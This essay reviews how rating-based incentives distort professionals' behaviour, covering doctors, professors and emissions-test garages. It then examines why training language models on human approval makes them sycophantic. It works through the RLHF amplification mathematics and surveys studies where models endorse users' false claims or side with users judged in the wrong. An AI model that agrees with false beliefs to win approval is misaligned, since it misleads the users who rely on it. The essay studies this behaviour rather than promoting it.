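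The results on spending are easier to believe, because patients often ask for tests and drugs and are happier when they get them. But higher spending is not evidence of bad treatment, let alone dishonest treatment. The survey did not record what doctors told patients or whether prescriptions were necessary.

### Pain scores and opioids

The fear that satisfaction scores distort treatment has changed US policy. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programme that covers most older Americans, Medicare, surveys patients after a hospital stay. In 2012 it began using the results to help set what it pays each hospital. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, the survey asked how often patients' pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it.

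Doctors' organisations and members of Congress argued that these questions encouraged hospitals to overprescribe opioids, which relieve pain but are addictive. *The Role of Patient Satisfaction in Hospitals' Medicare Reimbursements* (Liu, Gauri and Jindal, 2020) notes that physicians reported feeling pressure to prescribe them. In November 2016, CMS (2016) announced that it would remove the pain questions from the payment formula, though it said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect".

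The agency also replaced the questions with ones that asked how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and its treatment, which a nurse can do without prescribing anything. Some people in the field feared that even these would put pressure on staff, and the agency later proposed to drop them out of an "abundance of caution", as Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* describes.

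There is little sign that prescribing more opioids raised the scores, as it would have to for the pressure to work as critics feared. AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* describes a comparison of hospitals by the quantity of opioids their surgery patients obtained in the month after discharge. In the nine hospitals with the lowest quantities, 69.5% of patients said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the nine with the highest.

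These are averages for whole hospitals, and they compare pills taken at home with a survey about the hospital stay. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* comes closer to the individual patient. It covers a new pain protocol at a single institution for patients having keyhole surgery on the hip. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15, while patients' rating of their pain control went from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5. Only 25 patients rated their care under the new protocol, too few to detect a small fall in satisfaction.

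Doctors may still have prescribed more because they believed it would help their scores. A mistaken belief about what customers reward can change behaviour as much as a correct one. But the policy change is evidence of how widespread the worry was, not of how many prescriptions the survey caused.

### Student ratings and later courses

At most universities, students choose their courses and professors, so a popular professor may attract better students. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to sections of required courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used this random assignment to compare students' ratings of professors with how much the students learned. Their data cover 10,534 students and 421 teachers, and their main results concern introductory calculus.

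All calculus students followed the same syllabus and took the same exams. Professors divided the marking by question, with one marking question 1 for every student and another marking question 2, so no professor could win popularity by marking their own class generously. Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, again with randomly assigned professors. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each calculus professor raised students' marks, both in calculus and in the later courses.

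Professors whose students did well in calculus got better ratings on all six survey questions the paper reports. Professors whose students did well in later courses got worse ratings on all six, although only three of these results were significant at the 5% level. When the researchers ranked the professors, ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with calculus results and −0.31 with later results. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for ratings.

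The students correctly judged what they could see, and gave higher ratings to teaching that helped them with their upcoming exam. They couldn't yet know how well it had prepared them for aeronautical engineering, and nobody asked them to rate it again once they knew.

Carrell and West can only speculate about why the results diverged. Students of more senior professors did worse in calculus but better afterwards. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught closely to it, while others spent time on ideas that were useful later.

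The exam had the same fault as the ratings, because professors who raised calculus marks tended to rank low for later results. An administrator who replaced student opinion with exam scores would still have rewarded many of the wrong people. An objective test does not help much if it measures the wrong thing or measures too early. This part of the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.68, but the negative relationship in the underlying statistical model was too small to distinguish from zero.

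The effects are also modest. A professor who was one standard deviation better at raising calculus marks raised them by about 0.6% of the available points. Students at a military academy, who all have full scholarships and must take the later courses, may not resemble students elsewhere. Calculus was the most striking case. In an earlier version of the paper, Carrell and West called ratings across all subjects "poor predictors" of later achievement, which is a milder conclusion than saying that higher ratings predict lower achievement.

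The study does not show that ratings changed how anyone taught. Many universities consider student ratings when deciding whom to promote, which gives professors a reason to please students by covering less material or giving higher marks. As with call-centre agents, the missing evidence is a comparison between professors whose careers depend on ratings and those whose careers do not.

### When professionals change what they do

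The closest thing to such a comparison in medicine is research, cited by Fenton and colleagues, in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. Fenton and colleagues count these scans among the services that patients often request but that have little or no medical benefit. The research links the incentive to what doctors do, not just to what patients think of them. But practices that pay doctors for satisfaction may differ in other ways. For example, their patients may ask for more scans.

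The evidence from vehicle inspection is much stronger, although it does not involve ratings. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The driver wants the car to pass, and can take it elsewhere next year if it fails. The garage wants to keep the driver as a customer, because repairs and servicing can be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations from 2007 to 2010 to test whether stations became more lenient when drivers had more alternatives nearby.

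Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which characteristics of the car and the neighbourhood the researchers accounted for. The increase is small partly because 93% of cars pass anyway. The researchers calculate that one more competitor lets through about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

The researchers did not observe mechanics cheating directly, so they looked for patterns that honest testing would be unlikely to produce. Pass rates rose with the number of stations nearby, except at stations that test only the vehicles of a city, university or utility and have no customers to lose. If areas with more stations had cleaner cars or more skilled mechanics, pass rates at these stations should have risen too.

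Comparing older and newer cars is another way to check for cheating. An emissions test reads the car's own computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the computer's stored codes, but this leaves some of its self-tests incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-tests on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made it harder to hide faults this way. Competition raised the pass rates of the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

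Stations in their first year responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Most new stations closed within two years, and because the price of a test was fixed, they couldn't attract drivers with a discount. Competition had little effect on test results for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched stations.

This is the best evidence in any of these fields that wanting to please customers makes professionals less truthful, since a false pass is a false statement about the car. The pressure came from the threat of losing customers rather than from a survey, so it resembles an engagement signal such as return visits more than a thumbs-up.

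Emissions testing also differs from the other cases in why the customer is a poor judge. The patient with a cold presumably wants the right treatment but doesn't know what it is. The driver may know that the car pollutes, and prefers a false result because other people breathe the fumes. Better information would therefore help the patient choose without making the driver want an honest test.

### When ratings go with quality

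Satisfaction and quality often rise together. US hospitals with more satisfied patients have had slightly lower 30-day readmission rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, even after adjustment for the quality of clinical care. One plausible reason is that patients can judge how well someone explained their care at home, and a clear explanation both pleases them and keeps them out of hospital. Fenton and colleagues also note that satisfied patients are more likely to follow their doctors' advice.

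Ratings work best when customers can judge what matters by the time they are asked. Hotel guests have already slept in the bed and used the shower, which may be one reason satisfaction bonuses seemed to improve the hotels discussed earlier. Calculus students had seen the exam when they were asked, but they had not yet taken the engineering course. Asking too early can therefore leave customers unable to judge a service that they could have judged later.

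It also matters whether the professional has an honest way to please the customer. Doctors who refuse an antibiotic can explain why, suggest something for the cough and say when to come back. Patients liked at least one programme meant to reduce prescribing, and the trained providers at Included Health kept high ratings while prescribing few antibiotics. But these approaches take skill, and usually time. An employer who rewards both satisfaction and short visits makes prescribing more attractive, because it is quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need an antibiotic.

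Honest alternatives don't help when the customer wants a false answer, as some drivers do. A rule that made it harder to pass newer cars falsely protected the emissions test, even though their drivers had just as much reason to want a pass and garages had just as much reason to give them one. Stations with little to fear from losing a customer were also less inclined to cheat. Katz and colleagues' suggestion about parents who already know their doctor would fit this pattern. One disappointing visit probably won't ruin a long-term patient's opinion of a doctor, but a doctor who sees a stranger for nine minutes has only that visit to earn a good rating.

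## Why would rewarding approval make a model agree with false claims?

Long before anyone trained AI assistants on user approval, economists had explained why incentives can lead people to neglect quality, repeat the boss's opinion or give customers things they should not have. These explanations assume workers who care about pay and effort. A language model isn't paid, but the mathematics of training leads to a similar result without assuming anything about motives.

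### Effort goes where the reward is

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. If a factory pays for each part produced, workers may make more parts of lower quality or wear out shared machines. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

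In their model, workers divide their attention among several tasks, and how burdensome they find the work depends only on the total. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results. A worker who moves an hour from an unrewarded task to a rewarded one earns more without finding the work more burdensome, so a larger bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. The case for a bonus on any one task weakens as the other tasks become harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure one task well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

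People who rate an assistant, like patients rating a doctor, can judge friendliness and clarity better than accuracy. The multitask model therefore predicts that rewarding approval leads to neglect of accuracy, but it doesn't explain why an assistant would endorse a particular false claim. Teachers who drill basic skills are not teaching falsehoods. An answer can be both friendly and correct, so rewarding approval would favor a false answer only if raters approved of it more than the true one.

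### Matching the boss's opinion

Rewarding approval can make a model agree with false claims when the person judging its work has an opinion about the answer. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluation. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains Prendergast's model step by step.

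Suppose an airline manager needs to know how many call-centre agents to schedule for a holiday weekend. An analyst can estimate the number by studying past calls, and more work will make the estimate more accurate. The manager also has a rough estimate. If nobody will ever find out the ideal number, the manager can only reward the analyst for coming close to that rough estimate.

This works as long as the analyst has no idea what the manager's figure is. Both are trying to estimate the same number, so the analyst's best chance of matching the manager is to study the calls carefully and report the result. But suppose the study points to 60 agents, and a colleague mentions that the manager expects about 40. Reporting 50 will now probably earn the analyst more than reporting 60. The analyst may even try to find out what the manager thinks instead of studying the calls. Prendergast concludes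 that firms may do better without incentive pay. Workers then stay honest but have less reason to work hard.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute that firms must choose between effort and honesty. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they show that a suitably designed contract can induce a worker to provide both. If so, yes men result from badly designed rewards rather than from subjective evaluation itself. Another objection, from Overcoming Bias, is that the model implies a boss should hide their opinion until the last possible moment, but real bosses of yes men usually make their opinions clear.

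Users of AI assistants often do the same. A user might ask whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and add that they think it does. The assistant then receives the user's opinion along with the question, whereas the analyst needed a colleague's gossip to learn the manager's. If the user can't check the answer, one of the few things they can base their rating on is whether it agrees with what they already believed.

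### Errors that nobody complains about

A decade later, *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) examined officials who decide whether people get something they want, such as a green card. Their superiors cannot check every case, so they mostly investigate complaints. People complain when they are wrongly denied a green card but not when they are wrongly given one, so officials can avoid trouble by saying yes.

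The model makes this precise. Suppose an official believes that an applicant does not qualify, and is right about such cases with probability q. If the official refuses, there is a 1 − q chance that this is a mistake. The applicant then complains, and the superior investigates with some probability. If the official approves, there is a q chance that this is a mistake, but no complaint follows, and the superior finds out only through a spot check. The penalty for a discovered mistake is the same either way, so the official will refuse honestly only if

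(1 − q) × chance of investigating a complaint ≤ q × chance of a spot check

For example, suppose an official is right 80% of the time and a superior investigates every complaint. An honest refusal carries a 20% risk of a penalty. If the superior spot-checks 20% of approvals, a dishonest approval carries a risk of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The official is better off approving, despite being 80% sure approval is wrong. To prevent this, the superior could check at least 25% of approvals, or keep spot checks at 20% and investigate no more than 80% of complaints. Prendergast finds that the best policy combines the two, even though ignoring valid complaints looks like bad management.

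Officials are harder to keep honest when they are less certain. If the official were right only 60% of the time, and the superior still investigated every complaint, the superior would have to spot-check two-thirds of approvals to get the official to refuse honestly.

Thumbs-down clicks also miss errors that match what users already believe. Suppose an assistant agrees with 1,000 users who think antibiotics cured their colds, and corrects another 1,000 who think the same. If 30 of the corrected users click thumbs-down and none of the others do, all the negative feedback counts against the accurate answers. Collecting more clicks would not help. Someone would have to check the answers that nobody complained about, as the superior does with spot checks.

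In one respect, thumbs-down clicks are worse evidence than the complaints in Prendergast's model. In that model, people complain only when the official has made a mistake, because complaining takes a little effort and an investigation never reaches the wrong conclusion. A developer who feeds clicks directly into training skips the investigation, so a click from a user who dislikes a correct answer counts against that answer.

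### How training amplifies a difference in reward

An official who gives in has weighed the risks, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training can push a model toward agreement without any such calculation. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a model learns from a reward model trained on people's choices. The paper counts an answer as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief that the user has indicated, and excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

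They begin with the ideal solution introduced earlier. In their notation,

new probability of answer y = starting probability of y × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the sum of the multiplied probabilities, so dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. The β in this formula is the inverse of the β in the earlier one, so a larger β now means more optimization pressure.

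To see how this affects agreement, let A(y) equal 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the rate of endorsement is then

change = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is taken over the starting model's own answers. It is positive only when endorsements get larger multipliers than corrections on average. Since Z is always positive, training increases endorsement exactly when the covariance is positive.

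When the pressure is weak, an even simpler condition applies. If p is the starting rate of endorsement,

change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of endorsements − mean reward of corrections)

A little training increases sycophancy if endorsing a false claim earns more reward on average than correcting it, and reduces sycophancy if it earns less. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average reward the mean reward gap.

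### A worked example

Suppose the starting model responds to the claim that muscle turns into fat by endorsing it 30% of the time and correcting it 70% of the time. Each endorsement earns a reward of 1.0 and each correction earns 0.6. With these invented figures, the formula gives the exact new rates of endorsement and correction.

| β | Endorsements: 0.3 × e^(1.0β) | Corrections: 0.7 × e^(0.6β) | New rate of endorsement |
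|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 | 0.7 × 1.822 = 1.275 | 0.815 / (0.815 + 1.275) = 39% |
| 2 | 0.3 × 7.389 = 2.217 | 0.7 × 3.320 = 2.324 | 2.217 / (2.217 + 2.324) = 49% |
| 5 | 0.3 × 148.4 = 44.5 | 0.7 × 20.09 = 14.1 | 44.5 / (44.5 + 14.1) = 76% |

Corrections earn 0.6, but only the 0.4 difference between the two rewards affects how often the model endorses the false claim. If the rewards were swapped, the same optimization would make the model more accurate, and at β = 5 it would endorse the claim only about 5% of the time.

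Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). With four samples, the user sees a correction only if all four are corrections, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. The other 76% of the time, the user sees an endorsement, which happens to match the result of training at β = 5.

Best-of-N considers only which answer scores highest, not by how much. If endorsements earned 0.601 instead of 1.0, four samples would still produce an endorsement 76% of the time, whereas training at β = 5 would barely change the model. In practice, some corrections would score higher than some endorsements, and the shift would be smaller. The general formula is

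change = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, the result depends more and more on the very highest-scoring answers.

### Models that already know the answer

The term p × (1 − p) in the approximation is largest when the model is equally likely to give either kind of answer, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. If a model almost never endorses a claim, there are few endorsements for training to reinforce. If the model in the example started at 1% instead of 30%, its rate would rise to only 1.5% at β = 1 and to about 7% at β = 5.

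This protection has limits. Seven percent is still seven times the starting rate, and best-of-N with 100 samples would produce an endorsement 63% of the time. The relevant starting rate is also the rate after the user has stated an opinion. If a model correctly says that muscle cannot turn into fat when asked neutrally, but sometimes agrees with a user who claims it can, optimizing for approval can still amplify that agreement.

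Officials and models are both more likely to give in when they are uncertain, though for different reasons. Uncertain officials have more to fear from complaints. An uncertain model often agrees with a false claim and often corrects it, so even a slightly higher reward for agreeing can make it agree more often.

### When the average reward misleads

Under strong pressure, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose that endorsements always earn 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually well-explained one, earns 2. Endorsements then earn more on average, 1 against 0.2. If the model starts by endorsing 30% of the time, its endorsement rate rises at β = 1, as expected from the gap in mean reward, and reaches 42%. At β = 3, however, the rate is only 17%, because the multiplier for the excellent corrections is so large.

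A reward model might score corrections of false claims higher on average than agreement, but give its highest scores to a few especially charming responses that agree. Light training on those scores would then reduce sycophancy, while heavy training would increase it. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would get a misleadingly good result.

### How raters' choices become a reward gap

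Training amplifies a reward gap but does not create one. The gap comes from the comparisons used to train the reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula, worked in reverse, gives its size:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(share who choose A / share who choose B)

The 0.4 gap in the worked example corresponds to a mild 60–40 split among raters, which is enough to produce a model that endorses the false claim 76% of the time.

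Real raters compare many pairs of answers, but only pairs with one endorsement and one correction are relevant to the reward gap between endorsements and corrections. Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm above for each such pair and average the results. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices perfectly, this average equals the mean reward gap. The researchers treat a positive average as a measure of bias among the raters.

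Counting wins in the preference data could give the wrong idea of how training will change the model. The change depends on the average log-odds that an endorsement beats a correction, and lopsided defeats weigh heavily in that average. Suppose that 90% of endorsements are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsements still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

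The formula may also fit badly, because people's choices don't always follow a single scale. Raters may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters favor endorsement by 0.32 on average, but the best-fitting rewards favor correction by 0.07. They prove that such reversals cannot happen if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the errors in the fit.

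Raters might favour agreement both when one user says a diet works and when another says it doesn't. This bias is towards whatever the user believes rather than one side of the issue, so balancing the data between the two opinions would not remove it. Balancing might even teach the model more clearly that agreement earns the reward.

### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues first tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions to which an earlier research team had added a user's opinion. In some, the user suggests an answer but admits being unsure, as in the question about muscle and fat. In others, the user tells the assistant that its answer doesn't seem right and asks if it is sure.

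For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to stick to the facts. Three reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the supportive answers received a higher average reward. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than 15 times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest.

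This also means the rewards favoured the factual answers on most prompts. By the same theory, optimization should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. The results suggest only that reward models favour agreement often enough to matter, not that they do so in general.

The next experiment tested whether the gaps predict how a model's behaviour changes. The researchers divided the prompts by which kind of answer had received the higher average reward, then ran best-of-N sampling on a different model. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they favoured correction.

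The results went in the direction the theory predicted in both groups, but the test is partly circular because the same reward model sorted the prompts and then selected the answers. A reward model that favours agreement on a prompt should pick agreeing answers to it. The result is still informative because the gaps were measured on one model's answers, while the selected answers came from another model. A gap in average scores also might not have predicted which answers would score highest.

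The researchers also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and found that it was more sycophantic afterward across the full set of prompts, even though the rewards in the experiment favoured correction on most of them. The theory allows for this because a minority of prompts can dominate if their gaps are larger or the model is less certain about them. The reward used to train that model may also have differed from the ones in the experiment. Comparing a single pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

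The reward models may also have given higher scores for style rather than agreement, because a model told to support the user may write more warmly and confidently. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or emotional tone. Some of the prompts are also poor examples of false beliefs, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

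### What the theory leaves open

The theorems assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and training that reaches the optimum. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. The paper also derives a penalty for agreement that would cancel the amplification, but does not test it.

The mathematics also assumes that training can change a model's answers to one question without affecting its answers to others. In a real model, the same parameters produce every answer, so a habit of agreeing learned from questions of taste might carry over to questions of fact, including some that the model previously answered with confidence. This is consistent with the theorems but doesn't follow from them. The theorems also don't explain why the starting model in the example endorsed the false claim 30% of the time before any reward for approval.

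The experiments measured reward models and the answers those models selected, but not the human choices behind the rewards. The first step of the argument, that biased raters produce a biased reward, therefore rests on the proof and on separate research into what raters prefer.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeable answer may seem kinder and more supportive, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and pick the answer that looks correct to them. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person certainly holds the mistaken belief. The researchers conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters.

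If the conjecture is right, users' thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side votes would favour agreement more than paid raters' judgements do, because users are rating answers to their own questions. The paper does not test this. A direct test would have the people who wrote the prompts and people who did not rate the same answers.

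## Do people rate agreement above accuracy?

Training on approval makes a model endorse more false claims only if the people rating it tend to favour those endorsements. Shapira and colleagues worked out the consequences of this bias but did not measure it in people. Other researchers have looked for it in large collections of past choices and in experiments where people talk to more and less agreeable assistants and then rate them.

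Agreement and accuracy conflict only when the user is wrong, so a study that lumps valid and invalid claims together can overstate the problem.

### The first evidence from preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the first systematic evidence. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

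probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference in reward split into named parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

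Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that people chose an answer by more than about six percentage points. People would therefore choose the more agreeable of two otherwise similar answers at most about 56% of the time.

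Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. When the user is wrong, agreement and truthfulness favour opposite answers, and the regression does not show which one prevails. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared corrections with well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief. People tended to prefer the corrections but sometimes chose a persuasive false answer, as one would expect from raters who cannot check the answers.

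A later study of four preference datasets, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, also found that the chosen answers showed only slightly more social sycophancy than the rejected ones. Social sycophancy means affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image, rather than a particular factual claim.

### Three datasets with different results

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta made the most detailed comparison of preference datasets. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Their automated grader, described earlier, scored each answer from 0 to 6, with higher scores for more agreement. Clarifying questions, neutral replies and replies that left out a relevant concern received middle scores.

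They then calculated a win–loss margin, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. A margin of zero would mean that the more agreeable answer wins as often as it loses.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
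| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 60–40 split that produced many false endorsements in the earlier worked example. But that example involved a false claim, whereas agreeing was appropriate in many of these pairs.

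The margin also isn't adjusted for an answer's other qualities, which the regression by Sharma and colleagues tried to hold constant. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so if the more agreeable model also writes better, some of the margin reflects its writing.

Separating the claims by validity gives a clearer picture:

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
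|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own qualities | Too few pairs | Too few pairs | −7.7 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, which is roughly how sensible raters should behave. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, raters favoured agreement most when users made moral or interpersonal claims that called for correction. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

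Some of these differences may be noise. The paper reports any group with more than 100 pairs, and a margin based on about 100 pairs could be off by about 15 points by chance. The main breakdown also omits invalid factual claims, such as the belief that antibiotics cured a cold. However, a simpler measure gives a similar overall result. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference.

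### Who chooses, and in what role

The three datasets differ in who judged the answers and how. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users who pick whichever answer they like. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. The Community Alignment project recruited annotators to study how people's values differ, and each chose among four answers rather than two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this setting may lead people to judge an answer by their values rather than by whether it pleases them.

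This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions. For example, someone who has just defended their behaviour in an argument with a friend has a personal interest in the answer. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of people rating answers to their own questions.

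Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems right for the averages, but a model that learns to agree with valid claims could still carry that habit over to invalid ones.

### Assistants that take the user's side

Preference datasets record what people chose, but not how they feel after an assistant tells them they are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

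The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

People preferred the agreeing assistant in all three. On seven-point scales, they rated the quality of its replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher and were 0.61 to 0.96 points more willing to use it again for similar questions. Both differences were smallest in the live conversations. People also trusted the agreeing assistant's competence and integrity more. Willingness to return was a stated intention, as the researchers did not track whether anyone came back.

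One of the experiments varied the tone separately, making some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had little effect on the ratings, which suggests that participants were responding mainly to the verdict. In another, participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but both groups preferred the reply that took their side.

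The experiments are weaker evidence about accuracy. According to a 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers instructed the disagreeing chatbot in the live experiment to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the participant had done. Participants who had behaved well therefore had good reason to rate it poorly. The experiment shows that people prefer approval to blame, but not that they prefer a false answer to a true one. The imagined disputes come closer to testing that, because the forum's consensus supported the critical reply.

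None of the experiments included a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Without a neutral comparison, the gap in ratings could come from people enjoying support, resenting criticism, or both.

The agreeing chatbot also changed participants' minds before they rated it. In the live experiment, those who used it rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who used the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. People naturally think a reply is good once it has persuaded them. Participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so they don't seem to have knowingly traded accuracy for comfort.

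### An accurate assistant with lower ratings

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, so the comparison included the assistant's ordinary behaviour. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

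The researchers tested how well each version stuck to the right answer when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The objective version still had the right answer 81.9% of the time at the end, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without this pressure, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave in without changing its general knowledge.

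In a separate experiment, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about content moderation on social media, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, then rated it on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. For respect, it averaged 3.66, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on any of these measures.

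The baseline model already tended to agree with users. On one set of two-answer questions, it gave the answer matching the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Ratings therefore rose from a model that often disagrees to a typical assistant, then levelled off.

The topics were matters of opinion, so these participants never had to choose between a true answer and a false one. The accuracy scores come from different conversations. Naveed and Fain also did not separate disagreement from tone, so participants may have rated the objective version lower because of how it disagreed. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests tone matters less than the verdict, but it concerned judgements of people's behaviour, not discussions of public policy.

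### More flattery than users want

A larger experiment found that extra agreement can slightly lower ratings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how to calculate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone, some after talking to a typical chatbot, and some after talking to one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

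About 62% of the considerations the typical chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how useful and enjoyable it was. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would carry out this choice for 1% of them.

People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. Using a newer model instead of an older one improved the results by roughly three times as much. Still, this is evidence against the idea that users always want more flattery.

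Usefulness may have fallen because the more sycophantic chatbot also mentioned fewer facts and, in tasks with a right answer, gave that answer less often. In some of these tasks participants earned a bonus for a correct response, so they had a reason to care about accuracy that people discussing the four-day week lacked.

These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared agreement with disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable assistant with an even more agreeable one, and did not test one that agreed less than usual. Making an ordinary assistant more flattering may not raise user approval, but making it more willing to disagree could still lower it.

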